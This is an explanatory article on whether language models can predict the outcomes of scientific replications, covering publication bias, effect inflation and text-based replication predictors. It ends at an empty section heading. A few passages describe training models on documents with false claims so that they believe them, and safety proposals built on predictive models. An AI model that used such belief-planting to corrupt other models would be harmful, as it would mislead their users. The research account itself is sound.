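# Language models as predictors of replication outcomes and experimental results

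## Published claims, replications and the gap between them

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether such models can predict the results of scientific studies, particularly replications, which test an earlier claim on new data, usually with the original method. In some of these tests the models matched or beat human experts.

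Automated forecasts can help distinguish claims that replicate from claims that don't. In the second round of a public competition that opened in 2025, about 78% of the claims in the top fifth of scores replicated, against about 33% in the bottom fifth, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a report by the Center for Open Science, the US nonprofit that ran the contest. This is a little surprising because social science journals publish very few null results, so a model's training text contains mostly positive ones. A forecaster who took that text at face value would expect nearly every claim to replicate.

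When a language model correctly predicts that a finding will fail to replicate, it is unclear why it succeeded. The model may have learned to discount published claims, lowering its estimates to allow for the unpublished results and selective analysis behind them. Or the answer may have been in its training text. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, a free search page from an open-science network, pairs more than 4,700 findings with the outcomes of attempts to repeat them. The forecast would be the same in either case. Knowing how far the published record departs from the truth, and why, helps distinguish the two explanations.

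### What reaches print

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. A null result is one that misses this threshold. Publication bias is the tendency for positive or statistically significant results to be published more often than null results.

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) made the first count of significant and null results across a whole discipline in *It must be very hard to publish null results*. They used a language model to code 101,475 articles from 156 political science journals, after checking on a sample that it coded them better than trained graduate students. Of these articles, 39,820 used statistics. Among the abstracts of those statistical articles, 94% include a significant result, 18% include a null result, and 1.7% include only null results.

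Briggs and colleagues calculate whether political scientists could report so few null results simply because they are good at guessing. Suppose that three quarters of the hypotheses they test are correct, which is generous, and that each test has a 25% chance of detecting an effect that exists (its power), an average the team takes from earlier work on the discipline. Then 80% of all tests should produce null results. If each study runs five independent tests, about a third of studies should find nothing significant. For that to be consistent with the 1.7%, a study with five null results can have only about a 4% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. Over a range of assumptions, significant results are ten to a hundred times more likely than null results to enter the published record.

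Nobody can observe the share of correct hypotheses, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but the direction is clear. Even if tests had 50% power, which Briggs and colleagues consider implausibly high, and half of the hypotheses were correct, roughly 70% of tests should produce null results.

The count does not distinguish results that editors rejected from results that authors never submitted. Authors clearly withhold some results themselves. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, included researchers who had null results they thought worth sharing but had not yet tried to publish. Of these researchers, 69% thought journals were unlikely to accept such results.

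Papers report null results more often when their studies were registered in advance. Under pre-registration, researchers post a public, dated description of a study's design and analysis before they know the results. Among the pre-registered articles in the political science data, 6.3% have null-only abstracts, more than three times the overall rate, though 93% still feature a significant result. In a registered report, the journal also commits to publishing the paper before the results exist. Briggs and colleagues cite an early comparison in psychology in which 96% of standard articles had positive results, against 44% of registered reports. The difference is very large, though some of it may come from researchers choosing riskier hypotheses for registered reports.

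Selection also happens within a study. A researcher can keep or drop outliers, add a control variable, or split the sample by age, and then report the version that crossed the threshold. This selective analysis need not be deliberate. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to test claims from the social and behavioural sciences, gave the data from 100 papers to independent analysts, at least five per paper, and let each choose a reasonable analysis. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that only 34% of the reanalyses landed within a narrow band around the original result, although the analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. These figures measure how much the choice of analysis can matter, but not how often researchers exploit it.

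### The chance that a significant result is true

How likely is a significant result to be true? Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made the standard answer famous. It takes three inputs. The prior is the share of tested hypotheses in a field that are true. Power is the chance of a significant result when the hypothesis is true, and the threshold, usually 0.05, is the chance of one when the hypothesis is false. Then:

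chance of being true = power × prior / (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

If a field tests 1,000 hypotheses with a prior of 0.25, power of 0.5 and a significance threshold of 0.05, then 125 of the 250 true hypotheses and 37.5 of the 750 false ones produce significant results. About 77% of the significant results (125 of 162.5) therefore come from true hypotheses. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, put the same rule more simply in odds. The odds after a significant result equal the odds before the study multiplied by power divided by the threshold. Here that ratio is 10, so odds of 1 to 3 become 10 to 3.

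Publication bias does not appear in this formula. If journals rejected every null result in the example, 125 of the 162.5 significant results would still be true. But readers would not see the null results, and so would lose their best means of estimating the prior.

The 0.77 chance that a reported finding is true falls when several teams test the same hypothesis or when researchers analyze data selectively. Suppose five teams independently test each hypothesis, and readers learn only that at least one found something. With the same prior and power, Ioannidis's formula for this case gives a chance of about 0.59. Selective analysis has a larger effect. Ioannidis represents it by *u*, the share of otherwise null analyses that are reported as findings. If *u* is 0.2, the rate of positive reports rises from 5% to 24% for false hypotheses, but only from 50% to 60% for true ones. The chance that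 a reported finding is true then drops from 0.77 to about 0.45.

Ioannidis's conclusion that most published findings are false does not follow from the formula alone, because the result depends on the inputs. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect, but found the argument partly circular. The model discounts the evidence from any study so heavily that it almost guarantees a low probability that a claim is true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses another limitation, which is that the formula sorts hypotheses into true and false, whereas real effects vary in size. A claim can therefore count as true even if it is badly wrong about how much an intervention does.

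### How selection inflates estimates

This second kind of error can occur even when every hypothesis is true. For example, a treatment might raise scores by 0.2 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's scores spread) in an experiment with 50 people in the treatment group and 50 in the control group. With groups of this size, chance alone moves the estimated difference by about 0.2 SD in a typical run, an amount called the standard error. To be statistically significant, the estimate has to be at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.39 SD.

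So an accurate estimate can never be significant here. An estimate reaches significance only when chance inflates it to roughly double the true effect or more, which happens in about 17% of runs. The significant estimates in the right direction average about 0.5 SD, two and a half times the true effect. If journals publish only those, the literature will report a medium-sized effect when the true effect is small, even if every author behaved properly.

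Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the factor of overstatement the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the relative overstatement always grows as power falls. The researchers in the example would need about 390 people per group to reach 80% power.

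A 2007 analysis of 2,972 survey respondents found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for everyone else, a statistically significant difference of 8 percentage points. Gelman and Carlin judged from the large literature on births that any true difference should be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant estimate from a study of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and would point in the wrong direction 19% of the time. Readers can't discover this from the 2007 paper alone. They need to know how large such differences usually are, which a very widely read forecaster might know.

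### What replications find

The largest body of evidence on replication across the social sciences also comes from SCORE. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) report attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The most common criterion for a successful replication is a significant result in the original direction, and 151 claims (55.1%) met it. Another 24 gave a significant result in the opposite direction, and nearly all the rest were null. Some papers supplied several claims, and the replication rate is 49.3% if each paper counts once.

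The median effect size also fell, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, measured as a correlation where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. This is the same ratio as 0.5 SD to 0.2 SD in the example above. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that selection on significance could produce a drop of this size without fraud or incompetence.

A replication can miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original study in a way that matters, so Tyner and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures that 45% of the claims are false. They put the median power of their replications at 99.6%, but this is the power to detect the published effect size, and published effect sizes tend to be too large. In the earlier example, a treatment with a true effect of 0.2 SD was published as having an effect of 0.5 SD. A replication with 99.6% power to detect 0.5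 SD would detect the true effect only about 45% of the time. Many different mixtures of true and false claims could therefore produce a replication rate of 55%. For example, the rate would be about 55% if 77% of claims were true and replications detected 71% of the true ones.

The share of papers that replicated also depends on the criterion. The team applied thirteen, and the share ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the original and new data, so the original success counts towards its own confirmation. The lowest comes from checking whether the original estimate falls inside the replication's confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the new data. A large, precise replication has a narrow interval, so the original estimate tends to fall outside it even when the original claim was roughly right.

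Some of this spread is easy to dismiss. *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), a post on the psychologist Daniel Lakens's blog, argues that the thirteen criteria answer different questions, and that a replication should address the original study's question again, which is whether the effect is significant and, if the original paper made a claim about its size, whether the size is similar. That seems right, but it does not remove the statistical difficulty. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies with the sample sizes found in SCORE and concluded that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to settle the question. For a true correlation of 0.1, the significance criterion worked well only once the replication had about 2,200 participants, while the median replication in SCORE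 had 556. When they combined each original with its replication, their methods rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs.

This means that some of the outcomes used to score a forecaster are wrong. A model could be right that an effect exists and still be marked wrong because the replication missed it. Still, the outcomes are far from random, since human forecasters in SCORE's own exercises predicted roughly three quarters of them correctly.

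### What a model learns, and how to score its forecasts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in passages of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual one slightly more probable. After many repetitions over a vast quantity of text, the model can continue an abstract, a newspaper story or an argument in a comments section. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The first stage rewards the model for matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right. The training text includes journal abstracts as well as critical commentary, such as failed replications, sceptical reviews, blog posts and news about the replication crisis.

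A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data, as reported by its developer. The cutoff matters because the training data may contain the answer the model is asked to predict, a problem called contamination. A model cannot have memorized a replication result that first became public after the cutoff, but its training data may still have included doubts about the original claim.

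Forecasts are usually given as probabilities and usually evaluated with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match the observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the claims given a 70% chance of replicating do replicate. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher probabilities to claims that replicate than to claims that don't.

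A forecaster can be well calibrated but unable to distinguish claims that will replicate from those that will fail, or the reverse. Suppose 55% of claims replicate. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0.55 is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts can't be used to decide which claims to trust, and its Brier score is just under 0.25. A model that gives 0.95 to every claim that replicates and 0.85 to every claim that fails separates the two groups perfectly. Its Brier score is still about 0.33, worse than if it had given every claim 0.5, because its probabilities are too optimistic, like the published record.

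## Four ways a language model could forecast a replication correctly

Suppose a psychology journal publishes an experiment in which 20 students sort photographs of locked doors and 20 sort photographs of open ones. Each student then divides some money with a stranger, and those who saw locked doors give less (p = .04, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 4% of the time if the photographs had no effect). Psychologists would call this a priming effect, in which a minor cue changes what people do next. If a language model gave this hypothetical experiment a 25% chance of replicating, most psychologists would probably find the forecast sensible. The model could have arrived at 25% in at least four ways.

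The model might have memorized the result, which is called the contamination problem. If its training text included a failed replication of the door experiment, the model would only have to connect the claim with that report, without judging the experiment.

The model might repeat critical commentary. Psychologists have argued about priming research for years, and a model trained on those arguments could give a low forecast to any study that is called priming or is by an author whom critics have singled out. It could give the door experiment a low forecast for either reason, even if nobody had ever written about that experiment.

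A model might use cues in the claim, such as the small sample, the p-value just under .05 or a word like "surprisingly". The sample size and p-value are informative. If the photographs really changed giving by 0.2 SD, an experiment of this size would produce a p-value between .03 and .05 only about 1.6 times as often as it would if they had no effect, so the result is only weak evidence of an effect. A p-value below .001 is about 300 times as likely under a real effect as under no effect, if the study has 80% power. The model could have learned, without doing this arithmetic, that papers with small samples and p-values just under .05 replicate less often.

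Finally, the model might use general knowledge of people to judge whether the effect is plausible. With 20 students per group, p = .04 implies a difference of about 0.67 SD. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32, three times the median effect in the SCORE replications. A few minutes with photographs of doors probably could not affect generosity that much.

The four routes lead to different forecasts for other claims:

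| Route | Famous finding that failed to replicate | Obscure claim | Same claim with a new sample size or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the outcome | Low and confident | A guess, unless a replication appeared in the training text | No change while the study is recognizable |
| Repeating commentary | Low and confident | Depends on the reputation of the field or author | No change |
| Reading cues | Low only if the reported statistics or wording were weak | As accurate as for a famous claim | Large change |
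| Judging plausibility | Low only if the effect was far-fetched | As accurate as for a famous claim, if the subject is familiar | Little change, except through the effect size that the numbers imply |

The exception in the last cell can produce odd results. If someone changes 40 participants to 4,000 and leaves p at .04, the implied difference falls from 0.67 SD to about 0.065 SD. A forecaster who relies on cues would become more confident because the sample is bigger, and one who relies on plausibility might also become more confident because the effect is now small enough to believe.

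A correct forecast of a famous replication failure reveals little about how the model made it, since any of the four routes could have produced it. Forecasts are more informative when the claim is obscure or the statistics have been edited, and a later section describes tests that researchers have built around both. Models probably mix the routes, in proportions that differ from claim to claim.

### Criticism is evidence too

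It would be a mistake to quickly dismiss the commentary route as parroting and rank it below the plausibility route, which looks more like real understanding.

 

Small priming studies do often fail to replicate, as critics report, and a psychologist who had to bet on the door experiment would rely on those critics too. A model that repeated Gelman and Carlin's criticism of the 2007 claim that attractive parents have more daughters would also be right for a good reason, even though it hadn't done the analysis itself.

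Repeating what others have said is a weakness when the model has to forecast a claim that nobody has criticized. Suppose a hospitality journal reports that 40 diners tipped more when the restaurant smelled of oranges, p = .04. The usual objections to small priming studies apply equally here. A forecaster who understood those objections would give the orange study about the same chance as the door study. One who had learned only that priming has a bad reputation would give it a much better chance. That second forecaster could also be too pessimistic about a pre-registered priming experiment with 4,000 participants, which deserves a better forecast than its field's reputation suggests.

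Commentary is also easy to overcount. One failed replication can lead to a hundred blog posts, which together contain little more evidence than the replication itself. A model that learns from how often people repeat a criticism could become far too confident in it.

### Whether biased text must produce biased forecasts

If a thermometer always runs two degrees high, someone who wants to predict its readings from the weather needs to know both the temperature and the error. That person can predict the biased readings without being wrong about the temperature.

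*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model's training data to the output of a camera. The camera is everything between the world and the training text, including what people choose to write, what reaches the internet, and what developers collect and filter. Text depends on both the world and the camera, so a model that predicts text very well should represent both. In science, the camera includes journals' preference for significant results.

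A small calculation shows how training could reward this. The psychology comparison in the previous section found positive results in 96% of standard papers and 44% of registered reports. If nine in ten papers in a model's training text are standard ones, about 91% of all results are positive. Training penalizes a model more when it assigns a lower probability to the actual text, and this penalty can be measured in bits. A model that predicts a positive result with 91% probability for every paper has an average penalty of 0.44 bits per result. If it learns the separate rates for the two formats, the penalty falls to 0.32 bits. Training therefore rewards the model for learning that a paper's publication format is related to its result, even though most of the text comes from the biased format.

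Training may similarly reward a language model for keeping track of truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that false statements tend to occur together, so recognizing one helps to predict the next. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random.

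They then trained a very small network on sequences that paired two subjects with two attributes, such as a country with its capital. In each sequence, the attributes were either both correct or both random. The network first memorized the correct pairs. Later it developed an internal signal that separated true sequences from false ones, and used it to adjust its confidence in the second attribute. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) had earlier reported a compatible result in a full language model, where training on truthful answers about some topics also made answers about other topics more truthful.

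In the small network, however, the "true" attribute is only the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If a hundred textbooks repeat a false finding and one article corrects it, the same mechanism could mark the finding as true and the correction as false.

Similarly, someone who sees only the thermometer's readings can predict the next one from the last few without separating the temperature from the error. Detecting the error takes a second thermometer. Replications and registered reports serve that purpose in science, but they cover a small share of claims. For the rest, a model can match the documents well while treating the published effects as real.

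Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that the probability a model gives to correct solutions depends on the kind of errors in its training data. He trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts) assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from copying the frequencies in the data. When the errors all followed the same false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% across model sizes. It fell below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter.

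Publication bias resembles the false rule more than the random errors, because it pushes estimates in a consistent direction. The comparison is only suggestive, because these models were tiny and, in a different experiment, a model showed some preference for the truth over a single false rule. Real training text also contains arguments about which results are wrong, and Krestnikov's maths problems did not.

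Those arguments have their own selection problem. People choose which findings to replicate and which replications to write about, and a famous result that fails to replicate makes a better story than a dull one that holds up. Discussion of replication therefore probably gives too much space to notorious failures. A model that relied on it uncritically could give forecasts that are too low, while uncritical reliance on journal abstracts would make them too high. If a model did some of both, the two errors might cancel out and leave its average forecast near 55%, the share of claims that replicated in SCORE.

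A model also may not apply what it has learned about bias to a new claim. Researchers often describe publication bias in one paragraph and cite a single small study as fact in the next, and training rewards a model for predicting both paragraphs. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that models inherit the literature's skew toward positive results, and proposes asking them to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available at the start. Lee expects the models to be too optimistic about trials that failed, but the paper reports no experiments. Other researchers have since measured how much models inflate their forecasts, as a later section explains.

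### Completing a paper and estimating an effect

Whether a forecast is biased also depends on the request. Suppose a model has to continue the abstract of the door paper after the words "students who sorted locked doors gave". The best continuation reports a significant difference, because the text is evidently from a published abstract and published abstracts nearly always report one. If the model is instead asked to estimate what a new experiment with 800 students would find, the best answer is probably a small difference or none, and the model could give both answers without contradicting itself.

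The effect a paper reports can be much larger than the effect a new experiment would find. For the treatment in the previous section's example, 0.5 SD is a good guess at what a published paper reports, and 0.2 SD is what a new experiment would find on average. A model that predicts 0.5 SD for both is accurate about the paper but overestimates the experiment's result. A high score on completing papers is therefore weak evidence that a model can discount the effects they report.

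Changing the prompt may not be enough to move a model from one task to the other. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prompt is direct evidence to a predictive model only that certain text exists, not that the text is true. If the prompt reads "A much larger replication found that", the model is still predicting a document, and documents that report large replications are a selected group too. Even a web address at the top of the prompt is text that somebody could have faked.

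Developers train chat models further to answer questions, so researchers can ask them directly for an estimate. For example, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the effects. But a model can answer with the kind of number that papers usually contain, and readers can't tell from the wording that it has done so.

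### Learning which sources to trust

A model has to learn that some sources are less reliable than others before it can discount a claim because of its source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach this.

The researchers further trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about famous people, whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. In separate documents, they defined the aliases, for instance "xyz" as Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as the names of two sources. Definitions from one source always agreed with the answers to the questions, and those from the other never did.

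In a second stage, the team trained the model on definitions of new aliases from both sources, this time without any questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the sources differently, yet it later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if the definition had come from the reliable source.

The effect was small, though it grew with model size and became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. When the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones. A model that forecast replications this way would rate a weak paper in a respected journal as more likely to replicate than a sound one in an obscure journal.

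Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data, and one of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable source. On some questions, the model did better with definitions from a source it had not seen before than with definitions from the reliable one, and they could not explain why. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to distrust the unreliable source, which would still help it discount unreliable claims. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the original finding as the model inferring which source's reliability would explain the rest of its training data.

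Evidence from training on ordinary text is less direct, because it shows how quickly models learn, not whether they give more weight to claims from good sources. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learn faster when each document begins with its web address. One proposed explanation is that they learn to prioritize useful sources. It seems at least as likely that the addresses just help them organize the text, since labels for a document's topic worked about as well. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses let a model reach the same performance with 60 billion words or word fragments of text instead of 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more finely graded quality scores and topic labels can help.

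An Ars Technica report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes experiments in which researchers trained models on documents containing false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold medal. The models came to treat the claims as true even when the documents repeatedly warned that they were false, or when the researchers attributed the documents to a debunked conspiracy website. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, only reduced the average rate of belief to 39.9%.

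One commenter in a forum discussion of this work, *Negation neglect*, suggested a reason. A model that has read many true stories labelled "fake news" may have learned not to take such labels at face value. An informal follow-up, *gabeorosan's Shortform*, found that plainly stating that a document was false did little to reduce belief in it, but attributing it to a known fiction author or adding a credible expert's rebuttal reduced belief significantly. That is mildly encouraging for forecasts of replication, because a published critique is more like an expert's rebuttal than a warning label.

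Models also weigh sources poorly when the information is in the prompt. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news outlet had given a different number, and measured how much they changed their answers. The models changed their answers more for more reliable outlets only about as often as chance would predict. An outlet's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither mattered much. Newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones, but instructing models to rate the source first helped.

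In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a hinted answer on multiple-choice questions even when the prompt stated that the hints were right no more often than chance, or never. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model tested could fully keep an untrustworthy source out of a summary, despite instructions to ignore that source. These experiments concern text that a model reads while answering, so they don't establish what it learned to distrust during training. But they make it risky to assume that a model that can describe publication bias will allow for it when it reads a paper.

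### Predictive models as sources of truth

Some proposals for safe AI depend on learning what is true from a model that predicts text. Hubinger and colleagues want to use predictive models for difficult work, such as predicting the output of a long research project, by carefully choosing what they ask the model to predict. If the model predicts the published paper from such a project, its answer will include whatever distortions publication adds.

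*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of system, called a Scientist AI, that would model the world itself, "not merely human language", and estimate the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction between a claim and its truth into the training data. The door paper would be recorded as a claim that certain authors made in a certain journal on a certain date. Whether locked doors make people less generous would be a separate, unobserved variable, and the system would have to assign it a probability.

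A person or program has to decide when a scientific claim counts as an established fact, and that is difficult. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the organization developing the system, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement.

The 2026 design also has variables that represent which observations enter the data, so it could in principle represent journals publishing significant results and omitting the rest. Bengio and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the system will come to favour explanations in terms of facts over imitation of what people write. Their safety theorems also do not establish whether the data contain enough information to assess the risks that matter. For the door experiment, the missing information would be the null results that other laboratories never published.

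## Scoring a claim from its wording and statistics

Reading cues is the easiest of the four routes to study on its own, because a simple statistical program can do it without being trained on any text about the replication crisis. Researchers were building such programs before chatbots existed. Their accuracy shows how well a forecaster can predict from a study's statistics and wording alone. A language model has to be more accurate than these programs before its success suggests that it is doing more than reading cues.

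To build a replication predictor, researchers start with studies that others have already tried to replicate. They describe each original study by features such as its sample size and p-value, or by the words of the paper, and label it 1 if the replication succeeded and 0 if it failed. They then use a program to find the combination of features that best separates the successes from the failures, and use that combination to estimate the probability that a new study will replicate. A program with many features and few studies can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, so researchers test it on studies they held back.

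Studies of these programs usually report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the program gave a randomly chosen study that replicated a higher score than a randomly chosen study that failed. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Most of these predictors use tables of numbers or simple summaries of a paper's vocabulary, not language models. An exception is *Interpretable Research Replication Prediction via Variational Contextual Consistency Sentence Masking* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2022), which used BERT, an early language model, to classify papers of about 10,000 words as replicable or non-replicable. The program hides most of a paper's sentences and classifies it from the rest, so readers can see which sentences the decision was based on.

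### Predictors built on a few statistics

*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) assembled 131 pairs of original studies and replications from four projects in psychology and experimental economics. The replication succeeded in 56 pairs. The features used to predict replication included the sample size, p-value, effect size, citations, length of the paper and how the researchers paid participants. The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might split the studies by sample size and then by whether they tested an interaction, a claim that one variable changes the effect of another.

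On studies it had not seen, the forest had a median AUC of 0.79 and classified 69% correctly. Always predicting failure would have been correct for 57%. The forest was much better at spotting failures (80% correct) than successes (56%).

A few statistics seem to account for much of this. The three most important features were the p-value, the effect size and the power calculated from them, which contain largely the same information. A version using only the p-value and effect size did worse than the full forest but about as well as a linear model with every feature (AUC 0.72).

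Whether a finding is an interaction also helps predict if it will replicate. Only 8 of the 41 interactions replicated, against 48 of the 90 other findings. From this distinction alone, someone who predicted failure for every interaction and success for everything else would have been right for 81 of the 131 studies, or 62%, with an AUC of about 0.65. This test favors the rule, because the rule was drawn from the same studies. Altmejd and colleagues suspect that some researchers who fail to find a main effect look for one in a subset of their data. They also note that interactions need larger samples, so the replications may have had less power to detect them.

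The team also trained a program to predict the size of the effect in the replication. Replication effects in the data averaged 0.49 of the original size, and the program often predicted that effects in new studies would shrink by about half. Halving every published effect is a crude discount that requires no judgment of any particular claim, and the forecasts explained only 7% of the variation in how much the effects in the new studies shrank.

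Those new studies were 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science*. The team registered its forecasts before another project replicated the papers, and 71% of the forecasts were right. The replication project also ran a prediction market, in which researchers trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, so the final price can be read as a probability. The market was more accurate, with prices an average of 0.30 away from the outcome, compared with 0.43 for the program's probabilities. But the program had done slightly better than earlier markets on 55 of the studies used to build it, so more data could favor either method.

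Other researchers gave their programs the papers' text. *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019) describes a model trained on 96 replicated studies and tested on 317 others. Yang reported that it predicted replication better than the studies' statistics or individual reviewers did. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published work on this approach in 2020, and in 2023 they used a text model trained on 388 papers to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. They had removed p-values and sample sizes from the training text, yet papers with lower p-values and larger samples still tended to get higher scores.

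Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found that the scores also tracked things that should not matter. They rebuilt the 2023 model and found 37 duplicate entries in its training data, along with three papers labelled as both replicating and failing to replicate. Duplicates can put the same paper in both the training set and the test set, a small case of contamination. The duplicates do not seem to explain the model's success, however, because a cleaned and retuned version reached an AUC of 0.76, slightly above the original 0.74.

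The more serious problem was that scores varied with writing style. Papers with more nouns scored higher, while papers with more named entities, such as people and places, scored lower. The correlation between named entities and scores was −0.45, stronger than the −0.23 between the rebuilt model's scores and the p-value. Writing conventions differ between journals, so a model that learns from them could rank whole subfields by their writing style.

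### What wording adds to the statistics

In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) tested whether a text model only recovers the p-value and the topic from the words. They measured how much the text adds once a model already has that information. They collected 299 studies in psychology and behavioural economics that other researchers had tried to replicate in pre-registered work, and 42% of these attempts succeeded.

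For each study they recorded the p-value, the effect size, the statistical power, the number and kind of participants, and whether the finding was a correlation, a main effect or an interaction. They added the discipline, 45 topic keywords, the year, the citation count, and the number, gender and seniority of the authors. They also recorded facts about the replication, such as whether the original authors had advised it.

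The team then turned the text into numbers in two ways. First, a program learned from 2,420 other papers to represent each word by 100 numbers, giving similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, and the team averaged these over each text. Second, they counted words from ready-made psychological dictionaries, such as words expressing certainty, and measured readability and the shape of the narrative. They trained and tested their models on 10,000 random splits of the data. For the text describing the replicated study, the average results were:

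| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Statistics and other controls | 0.696 |
| Averaged word numbers | 0.703 |
| Dictionary counts, readability and narrative shape | 0.683 |
| Controls and all the text measures | 0.725 |

The text alone predicted about as well as the long list of controls, but adding the text to the controls raised the AUC by only 0.03. The combined model beat the controls alone in 70% of the splits. So the wording and statistics carry mostly the same information. Herzenstein and colleagues report that reducing the controls to just the effect size and p-value made no meaningful difference.

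Adding the text of abstracts to the controls did not improve the model's predictions, perhaps because journals prescribe how authors write abstracts. The AUC was 0.675 with the controls alone and 0.666 with the text included. A forecaster who sees only an abstract therefore probably can't learn much from its style.

In a different split, the team trained on papers from before 2012 and tested on 63 later studies. Including the text raised the AUC from 0.673 to 0.820, a much larger gain. Testing on later studies is also closer to how people would use a predictor, but the result comes from one small test set.

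### A sound study or only a style

Papers whose findings replicated tended to have longer sentences and more prepositions, quantifying words ("each", "more") and words of certainty ("all", "total"). Papers whose findings failed to replicate had more abstract language, more verbs about the future, more positive words ("strong", "important") and more uses of "we" and "they". They were also more often structured like a story, in which a conflict builds and is then resolved.

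Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors have a hunch about whether their finding is solid, and that it affects how they write. Confident authors explain exactly what they did, while those with doubts try to persuade. If so, the wording contains evidence about the finding, since authors know about failed pilots and alternative analyses they left out of the paper.

There are reasons to be careful with this explanation. The team tested about 60 text features without pre-registering the analysis. About seven passed the 5% threshold, when around three would pass by chance. The dictionaries also ignore context. "Positive" is among the most common words in both the certainty dictionary, which was associated with success, and the positive emotion dictionary, which was associated with failure. The feeling dictionary, also associated with failure, mostly picked up words such as "round", "hand"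 and "weight". Those words probably describe what participants touched or held, so they reflect a study's topic, and 45 keywords can't remove every difference in topic.

The team's cleanest comparison used six articles that each contained one study that replicated and one that failed. Each pair shared authors and a journal, yet 26 of 62 text features differed by more than 0.3 SD. But with only six pairs, chance alone would produce differences that large in roughly half of the features. The direction of the differences is stronger evidence, since 20 of the 26 matched the main analysis, although the features overlap and the main analysis included these articles. The studies that replicated also had lower p-values and larger effects, so their authors may have written more confidently because they had better results to describe.

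Whether the cue is sound matters more when forecasting new papers than old ones. Suppose the researchers who ran the door experiment ask a chatbot to rewrite their paper with longer sentences, more quantifiers and fewer uses of "we". The paper's score would rise, but the experiment would still have 40 participants. A p-value is harder to improve by editing, though selective analysis can lower it. Herzenstein and colleagues recommend retraining the model as new replications appear, partly because their findings might change how people write.

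### People and machines in SCORE

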